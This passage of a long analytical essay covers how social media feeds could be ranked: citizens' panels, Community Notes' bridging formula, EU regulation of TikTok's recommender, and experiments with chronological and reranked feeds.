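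They reply in part that higher-order preferences are more stable. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. If this is right, asking about higher-order preferences reduces the influence of recent recommendations, but does less to reduce the influence of a feed that someone has used for ten years.

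Greenspan explains that Frankfurt later emphasised "wholehearted" identification with a desire, which resolves any conflict among a person's higher-order desires. This offers another place to stop adding levels of desire, since someone who wholeheartedly wants to care about fitness needs no further level. But a feed could also have produced the wholeheartedness, because people can lose their doubts by no longer hearing the other side as well as by thinking the matter through.

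The regress shows only that no level of preference is free of all influence, which is also true of preferences shaped by parents, teachers or friends. A platform has to limit only its own influence over the answers it uses for ranking. It can measure that influence by giving random groups of users different feeds and later asking them all the same questions. Before it starts recommending a subject, it can also ask people how they want their interests to develop, then compare their answers with what they say afterwards. The experiment would show what the feed changed, and the earlier answers would help to show whether people had wanted the change. Ashton and Franklin are therefore right that causal evidence alone cannot identify manipulation, but neither can higher-order preferences alone.

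### Predicting considered judgments

Considered judgments are so expensive to collect that any large system would have to predict most of them. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that algorithms should infer people's mental states instead of only predicting their behaviour. It compares a recommender to a program that learns from radiologists. The program predicts the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, although its designers hope to obtain the judgments radiologists would make on reflection.

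Language models make such inference easier because they can process what is said in a video and, as in CTRL-Rec, what a person has written about what they want. A model can also write out a guess about a person's reasons for that person to correct. But a model trained on star ratings will predict star ratings, however capable it is. To predict what Irena would think after a Saturday with an engineer, it needs examples of people's judgments after similar discussions, or it must work out that the units are wrong. Working out that the units are wrong is fact-checking, and Irena might reasonably accept the correction without anyone having predicted her opinion.

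A model can predict a panel's considered judgments correctly for most videos and still be a poor basis for recommending them. Suppose the panel would endorse 1,000 videos out of 100,000, and the model correctly approves 90 per cent of these but wrongly approves 5 per cent of the rest. It then approves 900 videos that the panel would endorse and 4,950 that the panel would not, so about 15 per cent of its approvals are correct. The model would still be useful for choosing which videos people review, since they would have 5,850 to judge instead of 100,000 and would miss only 100 good ones.

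Considered judgments also change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moral Change or Noise?* that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral reasoning but ignore changes that come from inattention or bias. A model that treats every change as noise will keep relying on views people have abandoned, while following every change will mean learning from their errors too. Identifying the legitimate changes usually requires asking people why they changed their minds.

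If a platform predicts, even correctly, that 70 per cent of a citizens' panel would approve a rule, no one has yet agreed to the rule, discussed it or had the chance to raise an objection that the model did not predict. People who see a predicted score before making their own judgment may also be drawn towards it, which makes their judgment less useful for checking the prediction. A platform that relies on predictions therefore needs some people to keep judging a random sample of videos without seeing the scores.

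## Whose judgments should count and how to combine them

A platform that relies on human judges has to choose them, and the choice can change a ranking as much as the formula does. Volunteers are the easiest to find, but they are few, have time to spare and care more than most people about what others watch. On Tournesol, trust scores also favour people with university or health agency email addresses. This selection can do harm on topics like politics, religion or diet, where volunteers are unlikely to judge videos as everyone else would. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that volunteers who checked tweets for Twitter were harsher on tweets from the other political side and rated that side's fact-checks as less helpful.

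### Volunteers, weights and lotteries

Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose half of a country's adults are over 45, but a site has 900 younger contributors and 100 older ones. If 70 per cent of the younger contributors and 30 per cent of the older ones would recommend a video widely, the unweighted figure is 66 per cent. Reweighting lowers it to 50 per cent, because each older contributor then counts as much as nine younger ones.

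This method assumes that the volunteers in each group resemble the rest of that group. Suppose that the older contributors are mostly retired scientists, and that only 10 per cent of all older people would recommend the video. The true figure is then about 40 per cent, and no weighting by age will reveal it. Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because so much depends on 100 people. These 1,000 contributors give about as precise an answer as 360 equally weighted people would. And it rewards lying, since a fake account that claims to be over 45 gets nine times the influence of one that claims to be younger.

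The alternative is to choose people at random, as citizens' panels do. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) notes that Ireland has used such panels on abortion law and France on climate policy. Drawing names from a population register excludes the fake accounts that can flood an open website.

A panel chosen by lottery represents the public only if the people who accept an invitation resemble those who decline. If only three in a hundred accept, the panel again consists of volunteers, though they come from a much wider pool and include people who would never have found Tournesol. Pay and childcare help widen the pool further. Small panels are also imprecise. On an evenly divided question, a random panel of 100 can easily differ from the public by ten percentage points, so a vote of 54 to 46 is weak evidence of what the public would have decided.

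Organisers also have to decide which population the panel should represent. It could represent the platform's users, but recommendations affect other people too. When YouTube recommends a video about a Polish election, Poles who have never used the site may have more at stake than most of its users.

### Majorities, experts and bridging

Even a perfectly representative group needs a rule for combining its members' judgments. Suppose a site has 60 contributors in political camp A, 40 in camp B, and a separate panel of medical specialists. The table shows what share of each group would recommend each of three invented videos widely.

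| Video | Camp A | Camp B | All 100 contributors | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on camp B's leader | 90% | 5% | 56% | 20% |
| Vaccine explainer | 55% | 35% | 47% | 95% |
| Puppies | 55% | 55% | 55% | 10% |

A majority vote puts the attack first. If the camps always vote this way, camp B will always lose, despite having 40 per cent of the votes. Counting only the specialists puts the explainer first, but it gives people without credentials no say, even on questions where a medical degree doesn't help. One simple form of bridging-based ranking orders videos by the lower of the two camps' figures, which puts the puppies first. Under that rule, either camp can keep a video low in the ranking, and camp B does this to the explainer because it distrusts vaccines.

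Ovadya and Thorburn define the aim of bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, which allows productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. They call the signal in this example "diverse approval". A person can appreciate an opponent's post and still reject its conclusion, so diverse approval doesn't require the two camps to agree. Bridging also doesn't mean filling people's feeds with posts from the other side, which in some contexts makes conflict worse.

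Civic discussion sites have used similar rules. YourView, which ran in Australia before the 2013 election, published two figures for each policy proposal. One was the plain percentage of participants in favour, and the other gave the most weight to participants with the highest "credibility scores". Polis, which Taiwan has used in consultations on digital policy, groups participants by how they vote and shows how much support each comment has within each group. Both sites let readers see where the rules give different results. A feed can't do this as easily because it has to choose which item to show first.

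### When a majority is more reliable than its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when majorities can be trusted. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that each of three voters independently has a probability p of choosing the right one. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

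If three voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time (0.216 + 0.432). If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time (0.064 + 0.288). The gap widens as the group grows, and with 101 voters the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time in the first case and about 2 per cent in the second.

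Most people can probably judge better than chance whether a cookery video is easy to follow. On a technical question where intuition misleads, they may do worse than chance, and then adding contributors makes the score less accurate. Suppose a fifth of contributors are specialists who are right 90 per cent of the time about whether a vaccine video is misleading, while the others are right 40 per cent of the time. On average, half of the votes are right, so the majority verdict of even a huge crowd is as likely to be wrong as right. If each specialist gets two votes, 57 per cent of the votes are right on average, and the majority verdict of a large crowd will almost always be correct.

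There is also a formula for the best weights. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that a group of independent voters is most likely to be right if each vote has a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p)).

Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so the first person's judgment should count about five times as much as the second's. It is hard to find out how often each person is right. A site can test contributors on claims that fact-checkers have already settled. The results are better evidence than a job title, but they cover only the subjects tested. Job titles would not have helped settle the question of hand-washing in Semmelweis's day, because most doctors were wrong about it.

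Independence between people's judgments is just as important. Suppose that a popular video misleads everybody on one question in five, and that each person is right 75 per cent of the time on the rest. Each person is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but no crowd can be right more than 80 per cent of the time, because everyone makes the same mistake on a fifth of the questions. YouTube's viewers often share sources because the same system recommended those sources to them.

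The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, as "Is this video misleading?" usually does. Whether YouTube should recommend the video widely also depends on how much a video about vaccines matters compared with one about housing, and specialists in vaccines have no special authority on that. This supports giving experts more votes on reliability, as Tournesol's founders suggest, but not on everything.

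### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, a feature of X in which volunteers write short corrections or explanations to appear under misleading posts. It began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. It does not rank the feed, but it has to solve the same problem of deciding which contributions have support from people who usually disagree. It works as follows:

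1. A contributor writes a note on a post.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. Software estimates how much of the note's support comes from people who share a viewpoint, and how much remains after allowing for that.
4. X shows the note to everyone if enough support remains.

The third step uses a formula for the rating that person u will give note n:

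Predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average rating and i(u) is how generously the person tends to rate. The numbers f(u) and f(n) place the person and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's own helpfulness.

The software finds the numbers that best fit the ratings, without using any information about people's politics. Two people who keep disagreeing about the same notes therefore end up at opposite ends of the scale. The software also penalises large numbers, and the penalty is five times heavier for i than for f. As a result, the model attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can, and only the remaining support counts towards i(n). In the basic version that X has published, a note appears once i(n) reaches 0.40.

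Suppose 80 raters are at +1 on the scale and 20 are at −1, and μ + i(u) is 0.2 for everyone. The first group gives one note an average rating of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.1. If we ignore the penalties, 0.2 + i + f = 0.9 and 0.2 + i − f = 0.1, so i is 0.3 and f is 0.4. Another note gets 0.7 from both groups, so its i is 0.5 and its f is 0. The sizes of the groups don't affect these values, so X would show the second note and hide the first, although the first has a higher average rating (0.74 against 0.70).

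A single scale can represent only one divide among raters, usually the largest. If that divide is between left and right, a note that insults a small religious group can appear to have broad support, because the group's few members are scattered along the scale.

### Accuracy, speed, coverage and manipulation

The notes that X shows seem to be very accurate. In *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccination Misinformation*, Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes and judged about 97 per cent of them accurate. This is strong evidence on a subject where experts can check the answer, but it doesn't show how accurate the notes are on disputed political claims. Ovadya and Thorburn observe that information quality and agreement across divides appear to go together on Community Notes, but warn that this may not be true elsewhere.

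Coverage is much worse. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of contributors' notes on X had never appeared publicly. Many of those notes were presumably bad, so this figure is not an error rate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, came closer to one in *Rated Not Helpful* (2024). It collected 283 misleading posts about American elections for which somebody had proposed an accurate note, and found that X was not showing the note on 209 of them, or 74 per cent. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, but even a much lower figure would mean that bridging often hides correct information.

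The notes are also slow. According to the institute, the average time from writing to publication fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. A few very late notes can greatly raise an average, so a typical note may appear much sooner. But most posts get most of their views within a day or two, and waiting for ratings from both sides will always use up some of that time.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used simulated raters and notes. They found that bad raters making up 5 to 20 per cent of the total could suppress helpful notes that they targeted. Under the formula, a group of accounts can first rate notes as ordinary members of one camp would, which places them at that end of the scale, and then reject one particular note. The formula treats this rejection like a sincere objection from that camp. The study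 did not test X's defences against coordinated accounts, so it is better evidence of a weakness in the method than of how often anyone exploits it.

The evidence suggests that bridging is good at avoiding false approvals but misses much of what it should approve. That tradeoff makes sense for a note that appears under somebody else's post with the platform's apparent backing. It makes less sense for a feed, which always shows something, so when a good post is held back, another post takes its place.

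### Bland agreement and buried truths

Critics object that if a platform rewards content that nobody dislikes, people will make more of it. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that promoting puppy videos could raise approval across diverse groups without improving political discussion. They also point out that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, so a post expressing it would win approval from both sides. Some critics add that destructive conflict has sometimes driven social change, so a system that calms conflict may protect existing arrangements.

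The objection is most serious when one side is right. Suppose a correct note gets an average rating of 0.95 from one camp and 0.2 from the other. With the same numbers as before, its i is 0.375, and X does not show it unless the second camp's average reaches 0.25. X would also not show a true claim that only a tenth of each camp accepts, as with hand-washing in the 1840s.

One reply to critics of bridging is that other rules would often do no better. A majority vote would also bury a claim that 90 per cent of people reject, and engagement ranking would promote it only if it made people react. Ovadya and Thorburn stress that bridging aims to improve conflict rather than end it, that diverse approval is one signal among many, and that platforms adopted engagement ranking with far less scrutiny than critics now apply to bridging. A platform can also compare political posts only with other political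 posts, so that they don't have to compete with pictures of puppies.

This answers the complaint about blandness fairly well, but it doesn't protect minority views that are true. To protect them, a ranking needs a separate source of information about accuracy, such as specialists with good track records, and must give that source enough weight to override a camp's disapproval. Ovadya and Thorburn themselves suggest that bridging may need extra constraints where accuracy matters far more than mutual understanding.

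Adding constraints means deciding what people ought to agree about. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention made people less hostile to the other party but more supportive of political violence, and no formula can determine whether that is an improvement.

### Who has the right to choose the rule

At present the platforms decide whose judgments count. They know their systems best and can act quickly. Before the 2020 American election, Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, which included demoting posts likely to contain hate speech and posts with keywords about voter fraud. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Szymielewicz, of the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, objects that outsiders still know very little about what the company changed or what effect it had. She argues that no democracy should let a single company redirect political information without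 independent oversight. Her argument for oversight would apply even if all 63 measures were wise.

Experts can review accuracy, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much of everyone's feed should be about health. The public has a better claim to decide that. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau’s “General Will” and AI*, argues that a few companies have privatised public debate, and calls for public participation in choices about AI. Rousseau distinguished the general will, which aims at the common good, from the sum of what individuals want for themselves. Asking what YouTube should recommend widely, as Tournesol does, is close to asking about the general will, while asking people what they enjoyed is close to asking what they want for themselves. But a few thousand self-selected contributors cannot claim to express the will of a country, whichever question they answer. A citizens'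 panel chosen by a fair lottery has a stronger claim, although nobody can vote its members out.

Elected governments can claim a mandate that neither companies nor volunteers have, and courts can review what they do. But governments also have an interest in what people see about them. The European Union has gone furthest in regulating recommenders.

### What the European Union requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the serious risks their services create for society, including through the design of their recommenders, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the recommender. Article 38 requires at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling the user, and Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people.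 None of these articles specifies what a feed should maximise.

The European Commission enforces these rules for the largest platforms, and in 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok. In February it objected to the recommender and to addictive features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Findings on the protection of minors followed in July.

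The third set, on 6 November, concerned ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials knew of no similar enforcement action anywhere before this.

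Investigators spent two and a half years on their methods and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues' audit of TikTok partly supports the last point, because topics sometimes came back once accounts stopped pressing the button and watched videos about them again.

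The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms cannot design around them. This is understandable, but it prevents independent researchers from checking the findings. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its annual global revenue.

TikTok's risk assessment shows why the Commission was dissatisfied. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that could be a problem in large amounts. The company doesn't reveal how much repetition it allows. It rates the remaining risk as "Medium" and cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number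 of removals doesn't show whether dispersion works. A useful measure would be how many videos on the same theme people see in a row, before and after TikTok introduced dispersion.

Martin reports that in this case the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as viewing time. This goes beyond asking TikTok to reduce a harm, because it also dictates the recommender's objective. A platform might break up rabbit holes while still using viewing time, for instance by limiting how many videos on one subject appear in an hour.

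The proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission published on 17 September 2026, would write that choice into law for users under 18. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* that Article 10 would make recommenders give "primary weight" to explicit preferences and, by default, switch off recommendations based on minors' engagement. Platforms would also have to evaluate their recommenders by measures of quality, safety and mental health. KGI notes that earlier, non-binding EU guidelines already asked platforms to rely more on surveys and topics users choose. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal, and Morrison Foerster does not expect adoption before 2028 (*European Digital Compliance*, 2026).

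The rule would also affect some adults. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the design duties apply unless the platform has established that a user is over 18. An adult who declines an age check would therefore get the feed designed for minors. Schmon (2026) objects in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the proposal will spread intrusive age checks and undermine everyone's privacy. Setting different objectives for different ages has this drawback even if the objectives are good.

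### Harmful designs, prescribed objectives and free speech

Laws on recommenders differ in how much they require officials to judge what people say to each other.

| What the law requires | Example | What officials have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature | No autoplay for minors | Whether the feature encourages compulsive use |
| Offering an alternative | A feed without profiling | Whether the option exists and is usable |
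| Reducing a harm | Breaking up rabbit holes | Which subjects are harmful when repeated |
| Using certain evidence | Stated preferences first | Which signals count as stated preferences |
| Promoting certain content | Credible news ranked higher | Which sources are credible |

The free-speech objection is weak against the first two rows and strongest against the last. Much of a newspaper editor's job is choosing what to put in front of people, and a government that sets the objective of every large feed influences which lawful opinions get an audience, even if it bans nothing. A ministry could define "divisive" posts to include most criticism of the ministry, and a later government would inherit the same power. Szymielewicz, who favours stronger enforcement, admits that transparent and contestable criteria for quality news are "easier said than done".

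In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content standards as expression protected by the First Amendment. The majority said that a state may not interfere with that expression merely to get a mix of opinions the state prefers. It did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. A site that ranks videos by what its contributors think people ought to see may therefore have a stronger claim to protection than one that ranks them by predicted clicks.

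European law allows more regulation if limits on expression have a legal basis and are proportionate. Supporters of the KIDS Act can also reply that it leaves content alone. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, points out that the act almost exclusively regulates the design of services, so it doesn't depend on national or cultural standards for judging what children see. A rule that puts stated preferences first is neutral in this sense, because a teenager who asks for football gets football. The requirement to measure quality is less neutral, and much will depend on whether platforms or regulators define quality.

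The TikTok case lies between the two. Officials stress that it isn't about removing content. But nobody objects to a hundred cookery videos in a row, so to break up the sequences that do worry the Commission, TikTok has to identify videos about sadness or body image and show fewer of them. Some of these videos are by people describing their recovery from depression or an eating disorder, and some viewers look for them because they help. TikTok could limit repetition but let users lift the limit for subjects they have deliberately chosen. That would protect most people from drifting into such videos and still let these speakers reach their audience.

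Governments could also regulate who chooses the objective instead of choosing it themselves. A law might require the largest platforms to publish their ranking objectives and put major changes to a randomly selected panel, although whoever wrote the panel's briefing papers would have considerable influence. Hoang, in *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*, welcomes the Commission's tougher tone but also wants Europe to invest in alternatives that meet democratic standards, and names Tournesol as one. Panoptykon campaigned in 2021 for the DSA to make large platforms accept recommenders built by others, but legislators did not adopt the amendment. If they had, a Tournesol feed, a bridging feed and an engagement feed could have competed inside the same app, and regulators would have had less reason to decide which was best, though they would still have had to decide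 which one people saw by default.

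## What happened when ranking objectives were changed

Platforms and researchers have tried several other defaults, such as rewarding conversation or removing ranking. Some of these changes partly achieved their designers' goals, but the benefits were mostly small and the side effects were sometimes surprising.

### Facebook's push for "meaningful social interactions"

According to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, Facebook's algorithm in its early days optimised for clicks, likes, comments and total time on the site. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", hoping that people would spend less time passively watching videos and more time talking to friends. Facebook gave shares and reactions more weight, and multiplied the value of interactions between people who weren't friends by only 0.3 to 0.5.

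Similarly, the workshop participants mentioned earlier thought that actions requiring effort were generally better evidence of value than clicks. But people also put effort into arguments, and those with the strongest opinions are often the most eager to share them.

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, *Journal of Public Economics*, 2026) models what happens when a platform gives more weight to likes and shares. In the model, people want to know something that has a true answer, such as how beneficial a vaccine is. Their opinions and the positions of news items both follow bell curves centered on the truth. The platform ranks items by popularity, and people are more likely to click on items near the top. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight on likes and shares.

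People in the model like or share only items close to their own opinion, and people with extreme opinions do so more often. In the simplest version, someone who has clicked on such an item likes or shares it with a probability of

1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is the distance of the person's opinion from the centre, in standard deviations. The probability is 12 per cent for someone half a standard deviation from the centre, 39 per cent at one and 86 per cent at two.

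Each click on an item therefore raises its popularity by an average of 1 + ημ, where μ is the proportion of clicks that lead to a like or share. If people click equally often on items from both sides, μ is about 1.5 per cent for an item at the centre and 9 per cent for an item 1.2 standard deviations away. When η is 0, both items gain 1 from each click. When η is 10, the central item gains 1.15 and the other gains 1.89, so the more extreme item climbs the ranking and attracts more clicks. The most extreme items gain less, because few people have opinions close enough to an item that extreme to share it.

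Germano and colleagues prove that, in their model, raising η increases engagement but also polarises what people read and moves it further from the truth. They suggest taxing platforms on likes and shares, which would give a company that wants engagement a reason to choose a lower η. However, the model assumes that the truth lies in the middle of public opinion, and therefore that extreme items are wrong. Where most people are mistaken, an item's popularity with the centre would not protect readers from falsehoods.

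The article also uses surveys from Italy and the United States to study the 2018 change itself. It compares people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information with people who didn't, before and after the change. Afterwards, those who relied on the internet became more likely to report extreme political positions, and their affective polarization (the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own side and the other) grew relative to that of people who didn't. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio note in their 2025 working paper, an earlier version of the article, that the effect on extremism may not have been immediate.

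This is suggestive, but Facebook changed the feed for everybody, so there was no random control group. People who get their political news from Facebook may have been drifting apart for other reasons, and Italy held a general election only weeks after the change. But the surveys could pick up effects that a trial on a few thousand people would miss, because the change also applied to everyone writing posts.

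### Removing ranking on Facebook and Instagram

If engagement ranking promotes extreme posts, one remedy is to switch it off. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta did this for a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users, who got a chronological feed instead.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports an experiment that switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. After three months, their political attitudes and polarization had not measurably changed.

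A chronological feed removes a platform's penalties for low-quality posts as well as its rewards for engagement, which may help explain the increase in untrustworthy material. The "break-glass" measures mentioned earlier, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible, also came into force during the trial and changed the control group's feed. The chronological feed might have looked better against Facebook's ordinary algorithm than it did against this temporary version.

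A companion trial kept the ranking but showed people less from their own political side, to try to weaken echo chambers, in which people hear mostly from those who agree with them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the three-month trial of 23,377 Facebook users. For the treatment group, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that it predicted shared the user's politics, including nonpolitical posts. These sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group.

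Most of the posts that replaced the missing like-minded ones came from sources that leaned neither way. Few came from the other side, because few people follow many opponents. Users saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation. They also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts that remained, and an engagement-based ranking would normally respond by showing more of those posts.

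None of the eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is good evidence that echo chambers on Facebook weren't having a large effect that three months of a different feed would undo. The result doesn't exclude small effects, such as the fall of about 0.03 standard deviations in affective polarization that a later trial found. There was also little political content to change, since political posts made up 6.9 per cent of what the median American user saw on Facebook.

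### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Both 2020 trials changed the feeds of people who had used a ranked feed for years. A trial on X also moved some people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American users of X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. About three-quarters had been using X's algorithmic feed and the rest its chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people finished the study.

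The table shows differences in percentage points between people who had to switch and people who stayed on the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |

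All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the last column are. Neither switch affected affective polarization, which party people supported or how satisfied they were with life.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithm showed users 20 per cent more conservative posts and 27 per cent more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58 per cent fewer posts by news organisations. People who had switched it on were 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account at the end. Following an account puts its posts in the chronological feed as well. The chronological feeds of people who had been using the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of the other group.

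Switching to a chronological feed doesn't remove the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The 2020 trials may have found no effect because their participants had been following accounts that Facebook and Instagram recommended to them for years.

There are other possible explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and the researchers adjusted for such differences but couldn't adjust for personality. Only 1,206 of the participants started on the chronological feed, so the estimates in the middle column are imprecise. The change in views about Ukraine, for example, could plausibly be anything from 2 to 13 points. Most of the effect seems to have been on Republicans and independents. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally, or one whose owner had different preferences, might have had quite different effects.

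Removing the ranking also affected quality differently on the two platforms. Facebook users saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, while X users saw more than twice as many posts from news organisations. The effect of a chronological feed depends on what the algorithm had been demoting.

### Australia's proposal and Instagram's figure

Australia may soon try this nationwide. According to Constantin, its draft Digital Duty of Care bill, on which the government was consulting in September 2026, would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes the plan as making algorithms opt-in, with a chronological feed as the default. The difference matters because few people change their settings. Users who did nothing would keep the ranked feed under a prompt but get the chronological one under an opt-in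 rule.

Instagram's Adam Mosseri told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as half on a chronological feed. This is the company's own figure, and it is a maximum, not an average. A fall is credible, since time spent also fell substantially in the 2020 trials. But the size of the fall may be a poor guide to whether people leave. In the company experiments that Cunningham summarised, ranked feeds had only 1 to 9 per cent more daily users than chronological ones.

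As Constantin points out, the bill's supporters consider time on the platform part of the harm, so they want the outcome Mosseri warns about. Mosseri's statement that satisfaction also drops sharply is a better objection, and it would be stronger if Instagram published the survey behind it. But in the independent Twitter audit, users only slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological tweets.

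Mosseri also complains that brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed. Constantin replies that Instagram's ranking led these accounts to post so much. That may be true, but a chronological feed gives them an even simpler reason to continue, because every new post goes to the top. "Newest first" is a ranking objective too, and creators can exploit it. Limiting how many posts each account can place in a feed would solve much of this problem without predicting anyone's engagement.

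If the Australian government introduced its planned prompt for a randomly chosen half of users a few months before the rest, researchers could find out how many accept it, how long they stay with the new feed and whether they are glad they switched. Results from the X trial suggest that users should also get an easy way to review whom they follow at the same time.

### Moving hostile posts down

Other researchers have kept the platforms' ranking but changed which posts it favours. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested whether moving hostile political posts down the feed would make people feel warmer towards the other party.

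For an experiment in the summer of 2024, researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X. Each installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. About a tenth of all posts participants saw were hostile by this definition.

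After three days with no changes, the extension spent a week moving such posts far down the feed for some people and adding extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The two results support each other, but both are imprecise. The first could be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4.1. When questions appeared in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger, by 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by 4. The effects on anger and sadness were gone by the final survey.

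Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade a platform to change its ranking, but a study of this size could easily miss a change in engagement that a large company would care about. Germano and colleagues cite an earlier trial as evidence that curbing toxic content does reduce engagement. According to ProMarket, researchers in that trial hid toxic posts and comments from some of 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks in 2022.

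A newer trial found a more troubling side effect, a rise in anxiety and depression. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. For some of them, an extension hid rude or disrespectful posts and comments. Symptoms of anxiety and depression in this group rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the proportion with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

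Hiding the same number of posts at random had no such effect, so the removal of toxic posts in particular seems to have been responsible. Participants also became lonelier when toxic posts were hidden. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people learn what their friends care about even from angry posts, and miss this when the posts disappear. Consistent with this, the effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic. The researchers propose labelling toxic posts instead of hiding them, or being more lenient with friends than with influencers.

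This result is surprising and comes from only a few hundred people, so it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it. It also may not apply to moving posts down the feed, since people can still find them there. But it is a useful warning for advocates of collective judgment. Almost any panel would say that a platform shouldn't widely recommend someone's angry rant about a politician. The panel could be right about everyone else and still misjudge what the writer's friends would lose by not seeing it.

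### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

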